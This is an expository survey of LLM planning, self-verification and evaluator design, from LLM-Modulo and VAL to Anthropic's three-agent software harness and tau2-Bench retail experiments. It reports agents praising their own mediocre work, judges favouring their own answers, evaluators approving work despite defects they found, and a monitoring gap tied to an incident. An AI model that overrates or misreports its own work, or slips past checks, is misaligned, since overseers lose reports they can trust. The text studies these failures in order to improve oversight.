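In LLM-Modulo, a model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. "Hard" critics are programs, such as VAL or a simulator, that check correctness, for example whether each move is possible or a trip stays within its budget. "Soft" critics judge qualities such as style and may be language models. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every hard critic approves. Models can also translate plans into the formats the critics need and help write the critics' code.

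In this design, experts help write the rules once for each type of task, and users help complete the description of each problem. Kambhampati and his co-authors keep people out of the loop of proposals and criticisms, partly because taking part would use too much of their time. They also warn that a person who keeps prompting a model until the plan is right may be doing the planning for it. This is the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

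With VAL as the critic, the group reports success rates of 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages. On "Mystery Blocksworld", which has the same rules but misleading names for the moves and properties, the rate was about 10%. VAL still rejected incorrect plans, but the model rarely proposed a correct one. On a travel-planning test where the best prompting methods had achieved 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, automated critics raised performance about sixfold.

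The guarantee covers only what the critics check. A travel plan can pass the budget and variety critics and still include a museum that is closed that day.

A classical planning program can search directly for a solution to a task with complete formal rules, so such a task may hardly need a language model. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that these programs can be orders of magnitude more efficient where they work. They see the advantage of LLM-Modulo in problems too loosely specified for a classical planner, where several critics can each check one aspect.

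Another objection is that external checkers may be unnecessary. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that these checkers add development and computing costs, and that a model prompted with worked examples of a search can match or beat systems that use checkers.

The most direct challenge came from Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They had a model judge its own plans, as in the 2023 study, but told it to look up each move's preconditions, check whether they held, and write down the resulting arrangement, in effect carrying out VAL's procedure in words.

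With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, the loop raised the share of valid plans on problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 89.3%, using a majority vote of five critiques on each plan. With feedback from a perfect checker, the share was 91.5%. Most of the benefit depended on the instructions. On a separate set of problems with up to seven blocks, about 56% of first plans were valid. The loop raised this to 79.5% with the full instructions and a single critique per plan, to 64.0% without the three-step procedure, and to 57.5% when the instruction to verify each move was also removed.

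The 2023 judge may therefore have done badly partly because its prompt did not give it a procedure to follow. A prompt can also make a judge stricter. In the software-building system described next, Anthropic tuned the evaluator to be sceptical. But false passes remained the most frequent error in Bohnet's experiments. On their main test, with up to seven blocks, self-critique reached 79.5%, compared with 92.7% for a perfect checker.

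Bohnet and colleagues argue that most planning tasks of interest have no perfect checker, so a model that can check itself would be valuable. Their tests don't settle this, because they all used puzzles with complete formal rules. Anyone who can write out every precondition for a model to check can usually give the same rules to a program like VAL.

### Newer models plan and check much better

Language models can now plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan.

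| System | Problems solved (of 360) | Solved with all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The random names matter because the early models often failed without familiar words, which suggested that they were recalling similar plans rather than working one out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with random names than with the original ones. It sometimes recognized a well-known puzzle despite the new names, so memory may have helped. But in the four domains that it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer.

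Plans from better models still need to be checked. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 problems, almost a third, and an invalid plan from a language model can sound as confident as a valid one. Corrêa and colleagues discarded every plan that VAL rejected. They also note that the classical planners need only one ordinary processor core and use far less energy than the language models.

Judging has improved as well. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave models plans from PlanBench, a set of simple planning problems, and asked whether each was valid. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time and GPT-4o 80.4%. GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting valid plans, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 tended to accept invalid ones. GPT-4o rejected about a third of the valid plans, and 97% of the plans it accepted were valid.

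Ramani and his co-authors also had GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model for a separate program to check. This method was slightly less accurate, at 95.9%, and 6.9% of cases produced no verdict because the translation failed. Even an exact checker depends on the accuracy of the description it receives, and if the same language model writes both the plan and the description, the same mistakes can appear in both.

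GPT-5 had not written the plans, so the 99.6% does not measure self-verification. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters which model wrote an answer. They used 37 openly available models and nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each model judged its own answers, those of related models, and those of models from other families.

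They measured the benefit as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that were right before checking. By this measure, the gain in the 2023 experiment was about 59% − 40% = 19 percentage points for GPT-4's loop and 100% − 40% = 60 points for VAL's.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a judge in a different model family. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers were more similar to their own. In the two Qwen families where the researchers could compare models before and after reasoning training, the training made models better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

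One likely reason is that reasoning models already check themselves while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining errors are ones the model has already missed once. This is a reason for caution about designs that run the verifier on the executor's own model, as in the customer-service experiments described later.

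### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Many tasks have no right answer that a program can look up, so the judge has to assess quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names of the models that wrote them hidden.

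The researchers compared the rank that a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven gave it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model does not show a larger gap just by writing better answers. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did. All eight showed this gap, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. The gap was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. Naming the author of each answer reduced it slightly, so the effect does not depend on labels.

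Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a reason to doubt that such results show favouritism. A model's wrong answers tend to come from questions it finds hard, where it is also an unreliable judge. The researchers repeated four earlier studies with 16 models, most of them older than Ansari's, and added a control. When the judge's own answer was the inferior one, they replaced it with an equally inferior answer from another model and asked the judge again.

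The judges were often almost as likely to choose the substitute. Uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some models still clearly preferred their own answers.

Ansari's study does not include this control. A model that doesn't know about a drug interaction will leave it out of its answer and won't notice the omission when judging, which produces the same gap in ranks even if the model doesn't favour its own writing. Favouritism and missing knowledge both lead to false passes, but they need different remedies. Disguising the author's style might reduce favouritism, but missing knowledge has to come from another model, a reference work or a person.

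### Different models share errors too

Panels of judges from different model families, which Ansari and colleagues recommend, help less than one might expect because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with mostly ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

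More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also graded other models against one model's answers. That model overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

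effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time.

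Kohli chose many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was still equivalent to only about two independent votes in another test, where the models chose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

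These results are compatible with the larger gains that Lu and colleagues found across model families. A judge from another family shares fewer of the planner's errors than the planner does when it judges its own plans, but it still shares many. A check like VAL's avoids this problem because its verdict comes from the rules of the task rather than from a language model's opinion.

### When to rely on a planner or an evaluator

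Many systems have no VAL, or can't afford to run an exact check every time. Samani and Atkeson suggest treating a language model like a noisy sensor: measure how reliable it is in its particular role, then adjust how much the system depends on it. They list six things a system can adjust. For planners and evaluators, these are:

| What changes | For a planner | For an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment: who does the job | Another planner or a person makes the plan | Another judge, a validator or a person gives the verdict |
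| Influence: how much weight the output gets | Weigh the model's choice against estimates of what is feasible | Combine verdicts from several judges |
| Invocation: when to ask | Ask for a new plan when feedback from execution calls for one | Ask only when cheaper checks leave doubt |
| Oversight: whether to check first | Check plans before execution | Spot-check verdicts against a reference, such as human labels |
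| Persistence: how long to keep using an output | Stop a plan partway | Drop earlier verdicts if reference checks go against them |
| Latitude: what the model may choose | Limit the available actions | Limit the possible verdicts or scores |

Each change requires something else to rely on. A system can't reassign planning without a second planner or a person, for example.

The two roles also need different measurements. The basic measure of a planner is the share of its plans that are valid before any other component corrects them, which was 40% in the 2023 study. The 88% is the result for the whole loop with VAL, not for GPT-4 alone. An evaluator should be measured by its rates of false passes and false rejections.

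Samani and Atkeson then ask whether it is worth having GPT-4 check plans before a robot executes them. They use the study's 100 final plans, of which the judge would have stopped seven invalid ones and one valid one. If a check costs *c*, executing an invalid plan costs *L*, and losing a valid plan costs *M*, checking is worthwhile when 7*L* is greater than 100*c* + *M*. VAL would have stopped all 45 invalid plans and no valid ones, so using it is worthwhile when 45*L* is greater than 100 times the cost of one VAL check. A builder would need new measurements for fresh plans, because these 100 had already been through the loop.

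A system that adjusts its own checks can also stop checking a planner that has done well, and then it won't detect when the planner gets worse, perhaps after a model update. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample. They also warn that agreement between models overstates their reliability, and they advise builders to measure each model's errors against a reference on the same inputs.

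If no exact check exists, the system can ask a person when the planner is uncertain. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that scores several possible next actions. Its developers set the cut-off score using example instructions with known correct actions, so that the actions above the cut-off include the correct one with a probability the user chooses. This probability is guaranteed only if new instructions resemble the examples. If only one action qualifies, the robot carries it out without asking, even if it is wrong. If several do, it asks the user to choose.

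## Anthropic's three-agent system for building software

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a system in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator, all running on Anthropic's model Claude, build whole applications over several hours without human help. Nobody can write complete rules for "a good game maker", like the Blocksworld rules that let VAL check a plan, so the evaluator starts the finished program and tries to play a game.

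Anthropic's previous system needed a detailed specification from the user. One agent turned it into a task list, and another wrote the program one feature at a time. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". So the engineers cleared the session at intervals and started a fresh agent from written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. But agents still praised their own work, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre.

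The remedy was to add a separate evaluator. The idea came from generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones, although here the two agents only exchange text and files. The evaluator is also a language model and still tends to be generous, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

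### From one sentence to a running program

The planner expands one to four sentences from the user into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a wrong decision would affect everything built on it. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson of Anthropic, describes this problem in the previous system, where the first agent could list hundreds of features and later sessions then had to carry out its mistakes.

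The generator builds one feature at a time, in rounds called "sprints". Before writing any code, it proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator objects to weak tests or missing cases, and the two revise the proposal until they agree. The agreed proposal, called a "sprint contract", adds testable detail to a vague specification. For example, "users can edit levels" is too vague to test, but it can be replaced with a requirement that dragging the fill tool fills a whole rectangle with the selected tile. In one trial, the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria.

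The generator then writes the program, checks its own work and hands it to the evaluator. The evaluator uses Playwright, software for controlling a web browser, to click through the running program as a user would. It also inspects the database and the program's internal interfaces. It scores the round on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its minimum, the round fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

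The agents communicate through files. One agent writes a file, and another responds in the same file or a new one. The evaluator does not see the generator's record of its reasoning. According to AI Engineer, the team tried sharing that record but preferred a short structured handoff, because the evaluator can pick up the generator's mistaken confidence. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident for a similar reason.

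In the contract, the generator proposes the test for its own work, and an evaluator from the same model family approves it. If both miss a requirement, no criterion covers it, and the evaluator may never check for it.

### The game maker

The first trial used Claude Opus 4.5. Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the three-agent system the same one-sentence request for a 2D retro game maker. It was to include a level editor, an editor for the game's figures, behaviours for those figures and a mode for playing the result.

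| | Single agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | None beyond the request | 16 features in ten rounds |
| Play mode | Figures appeared but ignored the controls | The player could move a figure and play |

The single agent's program looked finished, but the code that connected the figures to the running game had a fault that nothing on the screen indicated. The three-agent version had a working core, plus animation, sound and a built-in assistant for designing levels. However, a figure sank into a platform after landing on it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked one level.

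The evaluator's reports were specific enough for the generator to act on. The evaluator found that the fill tool placed tiles only where a drag started and ended. The Delete key did nothing, because the code required two selections and a click made only one. A command to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker says this last kind of fault had passed the program's unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, so finding it required an evaluator that used the whole program.

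The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the roles, because the three-agent run cost 22 times as much as the single-agent run. A single agent given $200 and told to keep playing the game and fixing it might also have repaired the controls. Similarly, extra attempts may explain part of GPT-4's gain in Blocksworld.

### Calibrating the evaluator by hand

Rajasekaran first developed the scoring method on web pages, where quality is partly a matter of taste. The question "Is this beautiful?" gets inconsistent answers, so the evaluator scored four narrower qualities: coherent design, originality, technical craft and ease of use. Design and originality counted more because Claude already did well on the other two. Sample pages with detailed scores showed the evaluator how to apply the scale.

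Over 5 to 15 rounds, the scores rose and then levelled off. But Rajasekaran often preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one, so a higher score did not always mean a better page. Even in the first round, before the evaluator had criticized anything, the pages were better than usual, apparently because the generator had also read the criteria. The phrase about "museum quality" in the criteria made the designs look more alike.

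When the evaluator moved on to whole programs, it tested them poorly. It found real defects, then reasoned that they were not serious and approved the work. It also tried only the obvious uses of a feature, so it missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that a person would not have given, and rewrote its prompt to prevent them. After several rounds, the verdicts seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout faults, awkward controls and bugs in features buried deep in the program.

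More thorough testing would fix only the superficial checks. In the other cases, the evaluator already had the evidence and still gave the wrong verdict. A person can detect that error by reading a log, but not from a "pass" alone.

*Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) describes a related problem in buddyMe, an open-source system that also uses sprint contracts. The system's evaluator often gave a plan the passing score of 0.8 but withheld approval in the same answer. The developers decided to use only the score because they considered numbers more reliable. They don't show that the score was right in these cases, and the change turned every such rejection into a pass. Reading the logs, as Rajasekaran did, would have been a better way to find out whether to trust the score or the rejection.

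Hand calibration has its own limits. Rajasekaran gives no rates of false passes or false rejections, before or after the changes. The evaluator came to agree more with one person about the kinds of program that person was building. Prabaker says the scores are not very comparable between products, or even between runs. Wilson adds that an existing product needs an evaluator that knows its conventions, and that the full system mainly suits new projects.

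### A human who works before and after the run

The generator writes and runs the code itself without needing anyone's approval for any step, whereas in PentestGPT the tester ran every command and could refuse any of them. The human chooses the criteria, supplies the examples, corrects the evaluator's prompt and judges the finished program. This is the fourth degree on the scale of human control described earlier, review of the result only, although the human has a lot of influence on the standards beforehand.

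Correcting the evaluator improves the next run but does not fix a defect it has already passed, which stays in the program until someone notices. This is tolerable in a new program that nobody uses yet, because the developer can discard it or return to an earlier version. It would not be tolerable if the error were in a refund or a message to a patient.

Prabaker says human checkpoints are easy to add to the design. The run stops at a set condition, a person writes a comment, and the run continues. But the research aim is to find the corrections that people make repeatedly and put them into the prompts, so that the checkpoint becomes unnecessary. Prabaker watches a new setup closely at first and leaves it alone only once it has proved reliable.

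### Removing parts for a better model

The system was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran tried to simplify it. Each component is needed only if the model can't do something by itself, and a new model may be able to. Rajasekaran first removed a lot at once, but quality fell and it was hard to tell which removal had caused the drop. After that, Rajasekaran removed one component at a time.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work. The new model could build for hours without having the job split up, so Anthropic removed the sprints and the agreement before each one. The evaluator now inspected the whole program after the build. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately and built a program with fewer features.

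The simplified system then received a one-line request for a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took just under four hours:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First inspection | 9 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second inspection | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 min | $5.88 |
| Third inspection | 10 min | $4.06 |
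| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

In the first inspection, the evaluator praised the design but reported that several central features were display-only. The program lacked three things the specification required: a way to move a piece of audio along the timeline, instrument panels, and graphical editors for sound effects. In the second inspection, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, and that users could not split a piece of audio or drag its edge to resize it.

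The three inspections cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, but they led to two more rounds of building, which cost $42.77. Inspections and repairs together took up 43% of both the cost and the time. The cost of using an evaluator therefore includes the repairs it prompts, some of which may respond to false rejections. This run cost less than the game maker run, but the task was different, so the comparison doesn't show that the simpler design saved money.

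Rajasekaran used the finished program to make a short piece of music entirely by prompting its built-in agent. Claude could operate the controls but could not hear, and no change to the prompt could remove that limit. According to AI Engineer, listeners thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

### When an evaluator is worth its cost

With Opus 4.5, the builds were close to the limit of what the generator could do alone, and so were the faults the evaluator found. Opus 4.6 raised that limit, so the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks well within it, but it still found important faults in the harder parts of a build. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

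The invented evaluator from the router example, which rejects 80% of wrong work and 10% of right work, shows why this is plausible. For 1,000 pieces of work:

| Generator is right | Wrong pieces caught | Right pieces rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 8 | 99 | 93% | 0.2% |
| 81% of the time | 152 | 81 | 35% | 5% |
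| 20% of the time | 640 | 20 | 3% | 47% |

The evaluator helps most when the task is somewhat beyond what the generator can do reliably, but not far beyond it. When the generator is very reliable, almost every rejection is a mistake that sends good work back for repair. When the task is far beyond the generator's ability, nearly all the rejections are deserved, but almost half of the accepted work is still wrong. Even a perfect judge can't make up for such a weak generator, as VAL's results on the disguised version of Blocksworld showed.

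Rajasekaran's rule ignores how much harm an error would do. Catching eight wrong pieces in 1,000 is not worthwhile for a hobby game but may be well worthwhile for a payment system. The rule also assumes that the builder knows where the generator stops being reliable. Finding that out requires measurement, but Rajasekaran inferred it from reading a few runs. The next section covers *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), which tests planners and evaluators separately in controlled experiments.

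### How strong the evidence is

One Anthropic employee designed the system, ran it and judged the results. The account gives one run per arrangement for the game maker and one run for the music program. Nobody compared the programs without knowing which system had built them. Bias is unlikely to explain the difference between a game that responds to the controls and one that doesn't, but finer judgments, such as which program looks more polished, depend on one person's taste. The trials are good evidence that the design can work, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

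No outside group seems to have repeated Anthropic's tests. The nearest independent test is in mathematics. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents the same three roles to tighten the known limits on two mathematical constants. The planner picks one step of an existing proof to improve and writes a contract for it. The generator edits the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The evaluator, a different Claude model, accepts the edit only if it follows the contract and passes both Lean's checks and a separate numerical check. The system improved the published limits on both constants, although mathematicians have since found better ones.

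This team did compare arrangements at a matched budget. In the proof about Grothendieck's constant, the aim was to make a certain error term as small as possible, starting from 1:

| Arrangement | Error term reached |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0000025 |
| One model in a simple loop of attempts and feedback | 0.004 |
| Independent attempts without feedback | 0.071 |
| Full system without the prepared outline of the proof | No improvement |

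On the other constant, the simple loop did worse than the full system even with three times the budget. Extra spending can't explain that gap, though it might explain the one for the game maker. But each arrangement ran only once, and the simple loop lacked tools as well as separate roles. The experiment therefore supports the agent system as a whole but doesn't show that the division of roles made the difference. It also doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because all four arrangements used the same one.

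The last row shows that evaluators can pass work that is of no use for the task. Without the outline, the agents working on the second constant wrote 5,646 lines of Lean. The mathematics was correct and passed every check, but it did not move the limit. People had prepared the outline, which Li and colleagues say takes expertise because someone has to decide which steps the agents may change and what counts as an improvement.

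There is less evidence on written agreements about what counts as "done". Wang, Han and colleagues tried their contracts on five tasks. Three (60%) passed the first review, although the paper reports 80%. In the fourth, the evaluator noticed that the plan for a blog post lacked a step for making its charts. The fifth never reached agreement, and after three rounds the system adopted the generator's plan anyway. With that fallback, a contract can't block a plan that the generator keeps proposing. The developers also report that scores averaged 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the evaluator shared a session with the agent that did the work, but they give no supporting data.

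*EdgeBench* (2026) tested a related idea on a larger scale, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 working for 12 hours at a time. In one mode, the agent set a goal at the start and could mark it complete only once the task had been validated. This mode often did better than an ordinary continuous session, but not for every task and model. Keeping the goal in view for 12 hours may have helped as much as the validation.

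### Larger teams with fewer assigned roles

Other Anthropic projects in 2026 used many more agents and often gave them less structure. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agents worked without active human intervention, and the project cost $20,000. The finished compiler could compile the Linux kernel.

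In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by dozens of agents. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project, and a platform for dividing up proofs solved this. The agents checked one another's statements, while people, according to Anthropic's report, occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without the platform or a researcher to steer it. One lead agent and 999 helpers had only general tools, such as a shared database, and an automatic grader checked their proofs. They finished in 28.7 hours instead of 11 days.

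The newer model apparently no longer needed the platform, much as Opus 4.6 had no longer needed the sprints. But the second team also started with 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem, along with 47 results that the first team had already proved, so much of the planner's work was done before the lead agent began.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a less favorable result. Groups of agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams, while others had prescribed teams, including play testers, or a "CEO" who handed out the work. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow. Anthropic concluded that the models had poor taste in games and needed a lot of human direction.

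A program can test a proof or a compiler, but a game also has to be enjoyable, and naming some agents "play testers" did not enable them to judge that. A person wrote the criteria for Rajasekaran's evaluator and corrected its verdicts. The fantasy-game experiment had no comparable step, so it doesn't show whether such an evaluator would have made the games successful.

Calibration methods can also go out of date. The developer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had cut the tool's standing instructions by 80%. The team no longer recommended putting examples in them for newer models, although Rajasekaran had calibrated the evaluator partly with examples a few months earlier.

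Other parts of a harness have grown. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) compares three harnesses and finds that one, Deep Agents, is losing components, while another, Pi, is gaining session records and ways to recover from failures. Those additions help a long run survive a crash, which a more capable model doesn't prevent. Safety controls also remained in the second Fermat run. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect. Willison adds that the Claude Code team relies more and more on automated review for the outer layers of its product but still has people review critical changes.

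## Customer-service experiments that measure planning and checking separately

Rajasekaran's trials showed that a planner, a generator and an evaluator can build working programs together, but not how much each contributed. Measuring each contribution requires running the same tasks many times, changing one component at a time, and reliably telling right results from wrong ones, all of which researchers can do in a simulated shop.

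### A shop with a hidden check

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The retail part has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent serves one customer at a time and must follow the shop's written policy. It has six tools that look things up and seven that change the database, for example by exchanging an item or cancelling an order. A second language model plays the customer, following a written scenario that the agent can't see.

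A program checks the result after the conversation ends. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a retail task counts as solved only if the final database is correct and the agent has told the customer everything the task required, so a friendly conversation that ends in the wrong product exchange fails.

The check covers only the outcome, so an agent can break one of the shop's rules along the way and still pass. Barres and colleagues also measured an error rate of 40% for the simulated customers in the retail tasks, with critical errors in 12%, so some of the agents' failures are probably caused by these errors. They shouldn't favour one arrangement over another, but they make small differences harder to detect.

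### What a good plan adds

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Yukun Zhang, Kemu Xu and Yishen Chen used this shop to test planning and checking separately. Their planning experiment had five models, 24 tasks and 1,227 runs. An agent received no plan, a plan someone wrote for that task, meaningless text of the same length, or the chance to write its own plan first.

In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp. The prewritten plan told the agent to identify the customer, load the account and the order, and look for a larger bottle and a brighter lamp. The agent then had to present both exchanges with the price difference, wait for explicit confirmation, and exchange only the items the customer finally confirmed. The meaningless text for this task was 95 words from the shop's policy in random order, the same length and format as the plan. Any extra text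 might change how a model behaves, so comparing the plan with this control isolates the effect of the plan's content.

The main comparison paired runs of the same model on the same task, one with the plan and one with the shuffled text. The researchers left out one model that never succeeded without a plan and one task that required no change to the database. In the remaining 265 pairs, the plan raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, a net gain of 19 successes. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled the tasks at random 5,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. The middle 90% of these differences ran from 1.15 to 13.36 points.

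Nearly all of the gain came from the more complex tasks. The plan added 13.0 points on tasks whose reference solution had more actions than usual, and 2.1 points on simpler tasks. This is consistent with errors compounding over longer tasks, which have more steps a model can forget. But the result comes from a single split of 23 tasks, and Zhang, Xu and Chen treat it as exploratory.

The shuffled text doesn't seem to have hurt the agents' performance. Agents that received it scored 1.89 points higher than agents with no added text, a difference well within chance. If the shuffled text had confused the agents, the real plan would have looked better by comparison than it was.

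Still, the 7.17-point gain is fragile, because removing either DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen Turbo from the data makes the interval include zero. No single model's gain is statistically significant after correction for testing five models. The researchers also simulated a simpler design with one model and the stricter 95% standard. With 23 tasks, it detected an effect of about seven points only 14% of the time.

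Someone wrote the plans by hand, but the records don't show what information that person had. The plan for the lamp specifies that the customer prefers a mains adapter to batteries and batteries to USB power, and it covers what to do if the customer changes the request. An agent would normally have to learn such things during the conversation. The software blocked plans that copied long fragments of the hidden answers, but it couldn't detect plans that paraphrased the scenario. The experiment therefore measures the value of a very well-informed plan. A planner that knows only the customer's opening message may add less.

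### Plans that the models wrote themselves

When the models wrote their own plans, the results were mixed. These are the success rates on the 23 tasks, in percent:

| Model | No plan | Shuffled text | Prewritten plan | Own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60 | 57 | 71 | 60 |
| Doubao Pro | 52 | 59 | 64 | 59 |
| Kimi 32k | 12 | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen Turbo | 10 | 7 | 20 | 24 |
| All four | 34 | 36 | 44 | 39 |

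Only Qwen clearly benefited from writing its own plans. In matched runs, they raised its success rate by 15.5 points over no plan and worked at least as well as the prewritten plans. DeepSeek and Kimi gained nothing from their own plans, and Doubao did no better with its own than with random words.

Qwen and Kimi had almost the same success rate without a plan, so a builder couldn't have predicted from that rate which of them would benefit from one. Runs with self-written plans used between 6% and 37% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than runs without a plan.

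### A verifier that reads the end of the conversation

The second retail experiment covered six models, 16 tasks and seven arrangements in 1,547 runs. One arrangement added only a final verifier. After the conversation ended, the model that had served the customer received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and judged whether the task was complete. It could not look at the database.

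| | Accepted | Rejected | Ended without a claim of completion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 16 | 0 | 92 |
| Wrong | 48 | 83 | 6 | 137 |
| Total | 124 | 99 | 6 | 229 |

The verifier rejected 83 of the 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of the 92 right ones (17%). With its verdicts, 21.0% of all runs were false passes, compared with the 57.2% that would have been without them. The average extra cost was less than one cent per run.

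Checking reduced the share of wrong results from 59% overall to 39% among those accepted. Rejections were more reliable than acceptances, since 84% of the rejected results were wrong. If the shop sent every rejected case to an employee, that person would handle 43% of all cases.

The verifier was much better with some models than with others. The published rates for each model imply that the two DeepSeek models, which solved about 62% of their tasks, caught only 8 of the 32 wrong results they had presented as complete. The other four models solved about 26% and caught 75 of 99. One possible explanation is that weaker agents make more obvious mistakes. Their conversations may break off visibly, whereas a strong agent's mistake might be the wrong lamp in an otherwise orderly exchange. Another is reasoning training, which Lu and colleagues found made models accept more of their own wrong answers.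 A third is that the weaker models rejected almost everything. The study doesn't break down false rejections by model, so this remains open.

In a small trial with six airline tasks, the verifier again caught 61% of wrong results, but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones (41%). Error rates measured in one kind of business may not hold in another.

### A repair loop that doubled the cost

Another arrangement had an evaluator that worked during the conversation and could have the agent's responses repaired. One might expect this to be the better design, because it can improve the result instead of only refusing it. In the overall averages it didn't:

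| Arrangement | Right results | False passes | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 37.9% | 58.3% | $0.014 |
| Shuffled text | 38.3% | 59.6% | $0.014 |
| Prewritten plan | 48.1% | 50.2% | $0.014 |
| Rules for tool use | 41.9% | 56.8% | $0.015 |
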